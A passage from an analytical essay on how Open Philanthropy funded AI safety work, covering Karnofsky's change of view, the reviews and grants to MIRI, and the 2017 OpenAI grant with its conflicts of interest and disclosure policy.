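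| Jacob Steinhardt | Attended for Open Philanthropy | Won $88,050 for SPARC | Technical adviser |

Bostrom gave Open Philanthropy general advice about what to fund while it was making a decision from which he stood to gain. On May 4, 2015, less than two weeks before full proposals were due, he spoke to Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead, who had previously worked at FHI. The notes, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (Open Philanthropy, 2015), record that he advised donors to concentrate on problems that would arise only with human-level or superintelligent AI, because other funders would probably pay for work with near-term uses. He suggested backing capable people more than promising projects. He named MIRI's research agenda and recent ideas of Paul Christiano as examples of worthwhile work, and both MIRI and Christiano later won grants. Anyone investigating AI risk in 2015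 would have wanted Bostrom's opinion. The notes do not mention the competition, and nothing in them suggests that he lobbied for his own proposal.

In its 2015 account of the grant, Open Philanthropy praised the panel for favoring neither mainstream academia nor the existing safety field. It also acknowledged a tension with FLI, which was both its partner and was raising money from it. FLI had passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but when Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from it. They also noted that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, perhaps because the grants were small for the work involved in applying.

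The 2017 review was less positive about the results. Dewey, who by then ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Eight grants had gone to people or organizations in effective altruism that would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers relabeling their existing work as safety research, a risk Bostrom had mentioned in May 2015. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the program.

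Dewey had helped run the competition he was reviewing, and FLI staff read his review before publication. Its criticisms were still candid, but it mostly avoided naming projects to avoid damaging reputations. Outsiders could therefore learn that some grants had been disappointing, but usually not which ones.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in September 2016 in a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and a much longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that every important topic has a community of experts, and that if those experts ignored MIRI, they probably had good reasons. He had suspected that the difference between tools and agents was one of those reasons.

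He began to doubt this assumption in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered from them that their colleagues mostly took no interest in MIRI's topics, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, without concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation. By June he guessed that researchers were inactive despite a reasonable possibility that action would help, not because they had good reason to be confident that action was unnecessary.

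The reaction to *Superintelligence* influenced Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researchers making anything like his tool argument. Friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

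Karnofsky then paused the investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference, which Lempel and Steinhardt attended for him. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Karnofsky concluded from the open letter, the reports he received and everything else he knew that the strong hidden objections he had imagined did not exist, though he did not read the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

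Technical progress weakened the tool argument itself. Reinforcement learning made it seem that agents might be easier and faster to build than tools. His 2012 proposal had also relied on people being able to see what a tool was calculating and why, but deep learning systems were very hard to interpret. He still thought that tools might work, but he was less confident than before.

He said he was also influenced by improvements in MIRI's management and by the effective altruism community, which he had come to respect. The reasoning of Shulman, one of its members, particularly impressed him. He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about AI risk than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

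As a result, he decided to be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsement as a sign that an argument was invalid, and to give more weight to arguments that attracted attention from the relevant people in effective altruism. He would also spend more time on ideas that sounded "wacky" and need less evidence before concluding that experts had never engaged with an idea.

Karnofsky expected readers to ask whether new friends had changed his mind. He answered that his social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Beckstead and had heard more of the community's views through him, but his other housemates were not closely involved in the community. He had little other social contact with its members, though he met many of them through work.

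### How independent the evidence was

*Superintelligence* came from the same circle as MIRI's arguments, so Karnofsky's case rested on how other people reacted to the book. The network could not simply manufacture those reactions, but it did affect which ones he was likely to see. Two of the most prominent public figures to voice concern, Hawking and Musk, already advised CSER. FLI drew up the guest list for the Puerto Rico conference, and researchers who considered the subject silly had little reason to attend. It is still informative that people like Dietterich attended and that Norvig was on the committee, because neither man needed the network's money or approval. But they had publicly agreed only that safety research was worthwhile, which is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's thesis.

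Russell's judgment deserves more weight. He spoke to Karnofsky's colleagues months before the book appeared, and GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), describe worries that he explained in terms of his own field. Programmers who write down a goal for an AI may leave out something important, and if they train it with rewards instead, they still have to define when it has earned one. He had also run a workshop in the late 1990s on where the field was heading, and came away thinking most of his colleagues were not interested in AI's long-term effects.

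But Russell had not discovered the problem independently of the network. In the same conversation he cited Bostrom's "paperclip" example, in which an AI told to make paperclips pursues that goal to disastrous lengths. He already advised CSER, and by 2012 his textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work. His endorsement is like that of an expert who has checked someone else's idea. It supports the idea, but less strongly than an independent discovery would. It could also be counted more than once, because Russell was part of the book's good reception, helped to organize the conference, signed the letter and co-wrote the research priorities.

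Researchers' failure to produce a good rebuttal is harder to assess. Suppose Karnofsky began with even odds that a decisive objection existed. If there was an 80% chance that he would have heard it by 2015, then not hearing it multiplies the odds that there was none by 1/0.2, or 5, and raises the probability from 50% to 83%. If the chance of hearing it was only 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the probability rises only to 56%. Karnofsky explained the missing endorsements of MIRI by saying that most experts had never thought about the question. People who have not thought about a question will not produce rebuttals either, so the more this explained the missing endorsements, the weaker the evidence from the missing rebuttals. The book and the conference strengthened that evidence by bringing the arguments to experts' attention, but he reached his conclusion within a year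 of the book's publication, which gave busy people little time to write a careful reply.

Some replies did appear, including a long critical review that the AI developer Ben Goertzel published in late 2015 under the title of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*. Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation of AI development and perhaps for restricting it to a small group of government-approved researchers.

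Experts had also explained why they were not concerned before the book came out. Russell told GiveWell that an AAAI panel had looked at AI risk a few years earlier and concluded mainly that such technology was too distant to worry about. Two of that panel's leaders, Horvitz and Bart Selman, later helped organize the Puerto Rico conference, which suggests that they at least no longer thought it was too early to discuss AI risk.

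Karnofsky answered the objection about timing in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and added that it might also be more than a century away. A 10% chance could make early preparation worthwhile even though the panel was probably right that the technology was distant. But his estimate was partly influenced by his technical advisers, and he acknowledged that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views in an "echo chamber".

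Karnofsky may also have overlooked a version of his own argument in his organization's files. He downgraded the tool argument partly because he had not seen AI researchers use anything like it. But in the 2014 conversation, Russell, one of the best-known researchers in the field, contrasted intelligent agents with "theorem-provers", systems that only judge whether a statement is valid. Russell thought theorem-provers would be less dangerous because they could do harm mainly through people who acted on their answers. He said a powerful one could in theory check whether the design for an agent was safe, although experts disagreed about whether anyone could specify exactly what it should check for. This is close to what Karnofsky had proposed in 2012, but Russell did not think it made the risk negligible, so it was not the rebuttal Karnofsky was looking for.

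Progress in deep learning was the most independent of Karnofsky's reasons. His example of reinforcement learning was DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which played well regardless of who had paid for it. This evidence also bore directly on a premise of his 2012 critique, whereas the endorsements were evidence only of what other people believed. But success at video games is far from proof that powerful AI systems will be agents or that they will be dangerous.

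Karnofsky's social circle probably mattered more than his account allows. He treated it as an influence separate from the evidence, yet much of the evidence reached him through it. Friends told him that their colleagues had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk and that the book's points were new to those colleagues. Steinhardt, one of his two representatives in Puerto Rico, was an adviser who was about to apply for a grant from FLI. Even if they all reported accurately, what they heard could have been skewed, because people who are interested in AI risk tend to discuss it with colleagues who are willing to talk and hear less from those who are not.

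His growing trust in effective altruism and his concern about AI risk reinforced each other. He trusted the community more because it had recognized AI risk early, and that trust led him to take the risk more seriously. He openly said that his changes of mind had driven one another. The community also earned credit for choosing other causes, such as farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, but Open Philanthropy had judged those causes by its own criteria, and their results were not yet known. Two of his new rules strengthened the feedback loop by giving less weight to outside experts' silence and more weight to insiders' interest.

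In Karnofsky's defense, he had more reason than most people to resist the conclusion, because he had criticized MIRI at length in public and any concern for his reputation would have given him a reason to stay a skeptic. He took years to change his mind, published his reasons in enough detail for others to criticize them, and said that people who still held his old views were not necessarily unreasonable. He also refused to let nontechnical staff choose research projects, and said that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the FLI competition without an expert panel.

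In early 2016 Karnofsky's team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers whom they did not already know well, making a particular effort to find skeptics, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive of Open Philanthropy's views and goals. However, most had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent people whom the team thought likely to be highly skeptical declined to talk. Because the conversations were confidential, nobody else could judge the objections raised. They also took place a year after Karnofsky had accepted that the risk was real, and after Open Philanthropy had put more than $1 million into the field. He reported that the conversations made him slightly more positive about the cause. That is about as large a change as they could justify, given how new most of the researchers were to the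 subject.

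## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research, 2016 and 2017

Once AI risk was a priority for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky had to decide what to do about MIRI, which he had criticized severely in 2012. MIRI had concentrated on technical research instead of outreach since 2013, but Open Philanthropy and other donors in effective altruism found the results hard to judge. In 2016 Open Philanthropy therefore organized a review of the research before settling on a grant, which was the network's fullest attempt to judge its own work.

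MIRI called its main research agenda "Agent Foundations". It wanted a mathematical account of how an ideal AI system would reason and make decisions, because it doubted that anyone could make a very capable system safe without understanding its reasoning. Much of the work concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to statements that logic already settles but that would take too long to work out. For example, standard probability theory puts the chance that a very distant digit of pi is 7 at either 0 or 1, because the digit is fixed. Someone who can't calculate the digit would more sensibly say about 1 in 10.

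### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy examined four papers and one unpublished result, all from the previous 18 months and among those MIRI considered its best. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty. The other dealt with reflection, which is how a system can trust reasoning much like its own, for example when it checks a new version of its software.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah of Google Brain, and Amodei, who by then worked at the AI lab OpenAI. Two of them read each paper. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The unpublished result, called logical induction, got no outside review because MIRI had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's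 staff. The advisers met for a day with Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, by MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), reproduces an email in which Beckstead explained how the evaluation was divided. The outside reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning. Only the advisers would judge whether such work was likely to reduce the risk from AI.

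There was a good reason for this: few professors had thought about AI catastrophe, and their opinions on it might have been mere first reactions. But part of the question was ordinary computer science, and an outsider could have said whether practical AI systems were ever likely to reason in the way the papers assumed. Instead, Open Philanthropy's view of the agenda's relevance came entirely from its own staff and advisers.

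Christiano had written at least one paper with MIRI researchers. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favor results from newer staff, partly to see what an extra hire might contribute and partly to avoid older papers that Christiano might have co-written. This kept him from reviewing his own work, but he was still judging an agenda he had contributed to. The request may also have weakened MIRI's case. Soares thought a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory was the most likely to impress outsiders, with at least a 40% chance of doing so. The paper built on work Christiano had co-written. The review did not include it, and Open Philanthropy did not say publicly why.

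The advisers also had an interest that could have biased them against MIRI. MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant that all four had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". "Concrete Problems" proposed research on the machine learning systems that companies were already developing, and Open Philanthropy wanted to fund related work. The advisers were comparing MIRI's agenda with one of their own. One of them, reviewing a MIRI paper anonymously, listed other approaches that did more to solve the same problem, including papers by Christiano and by Steinhardt, but admitted that the list was a very biased sample. It is hard to say whether the advisers' personal ties to MIRI or their rival ideas may have influenced them more.

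### The verdict and the first grant

The published reviews, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), cover the three finished papers. Soares had sent Beckstead forecasts before seeing any of the reviews.

| Result | Soares's forecast that outsiders would call it "good" | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a theorem prover | 10% | About 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately |
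| Optimal predictors (draft) | 25% | Very mixed opinions; reviews unpublished |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | One outsider did not find it "particularly interesting"; the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| Asymptotic convergence | 8% | One outsider found gaps in the proofs; the other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two" |
| Logical induction | No forecast | No outside review |

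The first paper was the notable exception to a generally poor reception. It showed how a theorem prover could reason about proofs made in a system like its own. The outside reviewer called it exceptionally well written and an important milestone, though it had not applied the method to any real self-updating software. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of.

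Both advisers whose reviews of it are public nevertheless doubted that it mattered much for safety, because they did not expect practical AI systems to work mainly by proving theorems. One added that people might build "tool AIs" that weren't agents, much as Karnofsky had argued in 2012. Soares replied that the distinction made little difference to whether the research was useful.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second judgment "particularly tentative". Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Together, the five results were comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and the advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially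 more. The advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI could have used $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy declined to give that much, mainly because of its doubts about the research. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

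Open Philanthropy decided to fund MIRI mostly for reasons other than the quality of its papers. It wanted to reward MIRI for describing the value alignment problem early, and to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they spent on the review. It thought MIRI's unusual pessimism added to the variety of views in the field. It also worried that its own verdict might be wrong, since so few people were qualified to give one. It noted that Christiano had thought about these topics longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work, perhaps because he understood the problem better. But he had also worked with MIRI's researchers, and may have been optimistic because he shared their assumptions. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right, and Open Philanthropy may not have been able to either.

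Open Philanthropy also counted shared values in MIRI's favor, describing it as "particularly well-aligned with our values", especially on effective altruism. On the day MIRI announced the grant, Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, published a summary of how his views had changed. In the longer version, he wrote that one of the best things philanthropists can do is give open-ended support to people who deeply share their values and goals. A funder who cannot closely supervise a project has good reason to care whether the people running it want the same things. But shared values support a grant equally well whether the research is good or bad, so counting them weakens the connection between the review and the grant.

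Open Philanthropy thought it could have argued for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because it thought that amount would best signal its attitude, and it expected to give similar amounts to strong academic researchers. The review therefore ruled out full funding but did little to determine the size of the grant.

### MIRI's defense

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer conversations than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was correct, the poor reviews are only weak evidence that it had not. Suppose reviewers had a 95% chance of being unimpressed if MIRI had not made substantial progress, and an 80% chance if it had. Poor reviews would then multiply the odds that it had not by 95/80, or about 1.2. Someone who began with even odds would end up 54%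 confident that MIRI had not made substantial progress.

Soares also argued that two of the papers were poor evidence when read separately, and he had counted them as one result in the forecasts. "Inductive coherence" gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic convergence" gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the digits of pi seeming to turn up equally often. He agreed that neither algorithm was very interesting on its own, but said MIRI had been surprised that the simplest methods for the two tasks did not fit together. Its attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

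Yudkowsky had gone further in comments that MIRI shared before the review. He expected the techniques that would eventually matter to have very simple cores, which a reviewer would think anyone could have come up with. He thought that where MIRI's solutions looked hard, its researchers were still "flailing around". On this view, technical difficulty is a bad measure of progress. Some important ideas look obvious once stated, but many unimportant ones do too. A donor needs another way to tell them apart, such as whether other researchers use them, and that can take years.

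Two parts of the review are hard to reconcile with MIRI's defense. First, Dewey had the long conversations that the outside reviewers lacked, yet he was one of the three people who remained unconvinced and made the decision. Second, the theorem-prover paper impressed its outside reviewer, although Soares had given it only a 10% chance of doing so and thought it left out its AI motivation entirely. A reviewer with the right background could evidently recognize good technical work without first accepting MIRI's view of AI. But one success is weak evidence against Soares's forecast, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

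One outside reviewer also found weak steps in the main proof of the asymptotic convergence paper, which the published inside review had not identified, and MIRI added clarifications to the paper. MIRI described the outside reviews as "generally negative" but thought the criticisms reasonable, and conceded that its explanations might have been weak. It still believed that the papers were important steps, given what they had led to.

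Soares thought most of the remaining disagreement concerned two questions that no review of five papers could settle. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance than they did of changing which kind of AI came first. He hoped that MIRI's record of solving problems, or failing to, would make its mathematical intuitions easier to judge.

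### The 2017 renewal

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the $500,000 grant after a year. It planned a more thorough reassessment after two years, and said that to renew then it would probably need a stronger case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. In October 2017, before that reassessment was due, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant and close to the $1.5 million a year it had refused. The total was larger than the $3 million it had refused, and the grant would run well past the planned reassessment.

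Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. The first was a very positive review of logical induction, which MIRI had by then written up. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. It often learns to predict which statements are true long before it has the resources to check them. The method treats the probabilities like prices in a stock market. Roughly, the prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

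The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy said that the field generally regarded this person as outstanding, and that at least one of its close advisers agreed. It had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was similarly enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It did not name the reviewer or say how many people it had asked.

One expert's enthusiasm is strong evidence if Open Philanthropy asked one or two people and much weaker if it asked many. If a mediocre result has a 10% chance of exciting any one expert, the chance that it excites at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the evidence's favor, the expert was enthusiastic about a result that no outsider had assessed in 2016 and that MIRI had said from the start was more significant than the earlier papers.

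The review also addressed a narrower question than the one that had counted most against MIRI. It made Open Philanthropy more confident of the research's quality, but the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". Open Philanthropy now considered it much better established that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. A funder looking for a few enormous successes can reasonably act on that, because the opinion of one excellent and enthusiastic expert may be more informative about such a chance than the average of a dozen lukewarm ones. But many unusual projects would meet this low standard in the opinion of at least one capable person, so the review alone doesn't explain why MIRI got the money. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab because of one such review. It also considered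 MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive perspective, history and shared values.

The second reason concerned Open Philanthropy's other grants rather than MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

The renewal included one safeguard. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), it depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organization's costs, to help its grantees stay independent and avoid relying too much on one funder. Other donors therefore had to be willing to support MIRI too, though Open Philanthropy's decision might have influenced them.

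The safeguard did not last. Open Philanthropy reported no new technical review with either its two-year grant of $2,652,500 to MIRI in 2019 or its further grant of $7,703,750 in 2020. Both times it said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee for effective altruism support had set the amount. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy would provide $4.38 million a year, almost nine times the 2016 grant and roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

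Open Philanthropy was expanding its AI program during these years and could afford more long shots, so larger grants do not necessarily mean that it thought more highly of MIRI. Even so, the 2016 verdict limited MIRI's funding for only about a year. The doubts about relevance had been the main reason for refusing $1.5 million a year, and Open Philanthropy never said in its later grant announcements that anyone had resolved them.

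The review was more useful to outsiders than as a check on Open Philanthropy itself. MIRI's staff saw the write-up before publication, and Open Philanthropy still published a verdict that could have driven away MIRI's other donors. The criticism was credible because it came largely from people who shared MIRI's concern about AI and had no wish to dismiss the subject. In 2012 donors had little to go on beyond MIRI's arguments and Karnofsky's objections. After the review, they could read specialists' assessments of particular papers alongside Soares's replies, and reach a different conclusion from Open Philanthropy's. They could not use the review to judge whether AI was likely to be catastrophic, because nobody had asked the outside reviewers about that, and the insiders already thought the danger serious enough to work on.

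## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the end of published disclosures

In March 2017, between its two decisions on MIRI, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit AI lab in San Francisco. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and its mission was to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Most of OpenAI's work went into making AI more capable, so Open Philanthropy was now funding an AI developer as well as people who studied AI's dangers.

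The grant provided $10 million a year for three years in general support. One year's payment was about 1.5 times AI Impacts' estimate of what the AI safety field spent in 2016, and the three-year total was 60 times MIRI's first grant. Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a lab like OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organization focused only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment and on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a leading lab's interest would make safety research more respectable and create jobs in the field.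 OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this much broader arrangement in reply.

Near the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy briefly disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

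### How the ties could have affected the decision

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a lab that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI. People usually think well of a lab they have joined and would probably recommend it whether or not it deserved the money, so their praise is weak evidence. Open Philanthropy did not report what each adviser had said, or whether Amodei and Christiano stayed out of the comparison.

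The ranking has held up well, since OpenAI became one of the most important AI companies in the world. It was harder to judge whether a seat on OpenAI's board was worth $30 million, and outsiders had less visible influence on that judgment than on the much smaller grant to MIRI. In 2016, eight outside reviewers assessed MIRI's papers, and Open Philanthropy published most of what they wrote. For the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy's staff visited the lab's office, talked to its leaders and consulted other organizations, including AI labs and safety groups, but Open Philanthropy did not say what those organizations thought.

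Karnofsky's personal ties raise a different concern, because he ran the funder and also took the board seat. OpenAI had no shareholders in 2017, so the grant could not raise the value of anyone's shares. But it strengthened the employer of his future brother-in-law, and living with two OpenAI researchers may have led him to trust the lab more than a stranger would have. Open Philanthropy listed "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage of the partnership because they would help communication. They plausibly would, but they were also a reason to be wary of the grant.

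It is hard to tell whether the ties mattered, because there was no equally promising lab without personal ties to Open Philanthropy to compare with OpenAI. The only other lab Open Philanthropy rated as highly was DeepMind, which belonged to Google and could hardly have offered a charity a similar role.

A funder may also become reluctant to criticize its partner. OpenAI initially emphasized distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy disagreed because some breakthroughs might be too dangerous to share. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It attributed the change to OpenAI's more recent writing and said it would not be surprised by new disagreements. OpenAI's staff read the announcement before publication, as MIRI's staff had with theirs.

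When Karnofsky became a director, he also took on duties to OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now warns in general terms that a director's duties of confidentiality and loyalty can conflict with the same person's job at the funder. It discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend meetings as observers instead.

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask, when the grant ended, whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders still have little evidence on that question. Moskovitz later said in an online discussion that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but added that he was unsure what he could legally share. Another participant recalled someone at Open Philanthropy saying that the board seat had led to positive changes, but that a confidentiality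 agreement prevented them from describing those changes. If so, the public cannot verify the grant's main benefit.

Silence of this kind is hard to interpret, because a funder that says nothing critical may agree with its partner, may be arguing with it in private, or may not want to spoil a friendship. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business.

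### The change of August 2017

Five months after announcing the grant, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing its staff's relationships with grantees. It also deleted most of the disclosures it had already published, but not the one about OpenAI. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says it kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed in order to understand the basic case for a grant.

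The change affected what outsiders knew, but staff who investigated grants still had to tell the people who approved the grants about any relationship that might be relevant, and to disclose it if in doubt.

Open Philanthropy gave two justifications for the policy. The first was that refusing every grant that involved a personal connection would mean passing over some of its best opportunities. Karnofsky had made the same argument in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was still publishing disclosures. This argument supports letting people with ties take part, but not withholding disclosures. The second justification was privacy. Open Philanthropy said that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the lives of staff and grantees, and that its views on what was important to share had changed.

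The privacy concern is serious. A junior employee who starts dating someone at a research institute has not chosen a public life, and a note about it on a website could embarrass both of them long after the relationship ends. Privacy is a weaker reason to conceal the ties of an executive director who is about to join a grantee's board. Open Philanthropy could also have published figures without names, such as the number of grants in which an investigator had a close tie and how often the investigator stepped aside.

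The objection is that outsiders can no longer check which grants involve close personal ties. Suppose that one grant in five does. While a funder publishes every tie, a reader who sees no disclosure can conclude that the grant almost certainly doesn't involve one. Once the funder stops, a grant with no disclosure has a one in five chance of involving a tie. Careful readers then have to be a little suspicious of every grant, including the 80% that deserve no suspicion. They also can no longer investigate whether grants to friends are larger or less successful than others.

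GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, continued to publish disclosures. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), two months before it changed its policy. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), which GiveWell was still updating in May 2025, includes ties as minor as a former employee who rented an apartment from a grantee's board member. It still states that Karnofsky once shared a house with a friend of a founder of GiveDirectly, a charity GiveWell recommended, and that the founder had stayed there.

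GiveWell advises the public on where to donate, whereas Open Philanthropy was mostly spending one couple's money. Open Philanthropy said it might still disclose a relationship when this would help other donors. But it had worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement, and donors who see a grant that way have good reason to ask which of the people involved were friends.

The internal rules have become more detailed since then. Coefficient Giving requires each grant investigator to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and to update it at least once a year. The relationships include relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team then recommends what to do, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. In 2025 Open Philanthropy cited a staff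 member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee as a clear example of a conflict. Neither version of the policy provides for disclosing individual cases to the public.

These rules would probably have helped in 2017 if a junior staff member had been engaged to an OpenAI researcher's sister. They would have helped less with Karnofsky, because the legal team makes its recommendations "in consultation with leadership", and he led the organization. Internal disclosure works best when the person with the conflict has a superior who doesn't share it. When the leader has the conflict, the natural check is a board or an outside audience.

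### Whether the grant did harm

Critics within effective altruism worry that the grant sped up AI development. They argue that the $30 million let OpenAI do more research than it otherwise could have, and that without it the lab would have had to accept worse terms from another funder. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, the grant could have increased the risks from AI that it was meant to reduce.

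Moskovitz replied that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway. It already existed, and he saw effectively no chance that it would have failed to get started without the grant. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so held its 2019 fundraising round and created its for-profit company earlier. Alternatively, its original funders might have given more. He hoped that taking part had slowed OpenAI down, and doubted that it had sped anything up.

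One critic answered with a simple model. Advancing the state of the art is like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract large investors. The grant paid for 30 draws, and what they were worth depends on how many OpenAI could already afford:

| Draws affordable without the grant | Chance of a breakthrough without it | Chance with 30 more draws |
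|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 73% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

OpenAI's original backers, who included Elon Musk, had promised up to $1 billion, or 1,000 draws. Moskovitz said that OpenAI should in theory have been able to call on that money. If so, the grant made practically no difference to OpenAI's chances, though it may have made a noticeable difference if the backers could not be relied on to keep their promises.

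Moskovitz also rejected the model itself. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and had seen investors fund it because they liked its story and saw smaller signs of progress along the way. OpenAI's researchers had excellent reputations, so he thought it could have raised $30 million without a spectacular result. The money was largely his, so he is not a neutral witness, but he had reread messages from the time and discussed the matter with Karnofsky. His account is plausible, though a lab that can find other money may still have to wait for it or give something up in return.

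But if the money was easy to replace, it did little good or harm, and the case for the grant rests entirely on the board seat. The critics asked why OpenAI would give up something so valuable if it had other options. Moskovitz answered that young organizations routinely offer seats to major backers and lose little by it. His answer makes it less likely that OpenAI was desperate, but it also suggests that the seat carried little power. One director can be outvoted, so Karnofsky would have had to rely mainly on persuasion.

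The best public evidence on how well persuasion worked comes from employees who left OpenAI. Seven of them, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that they did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Amodei's advice had helped Open Philanthropy choose OpenAI, but four years later he no longer thought it was the right place to do the work, even with Karnofsky on the board. OpenAI might have been even more careless without Karnofsky, but the partnership had not made it a lab where safety-minded staff were content to stay.

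### The network's stake in Anthropic

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year in which his wife and brother-in-law founded its competitor. Several people who had paid for AI safety research, or advised those who did, then acquired ties to Anthropic:

| Person | Role in funding | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Technical adviser to Open Philanthropy | Co-founder and chief executive |
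| Daniela Amodei | Member of GiveWell's board | Co-founder and president |
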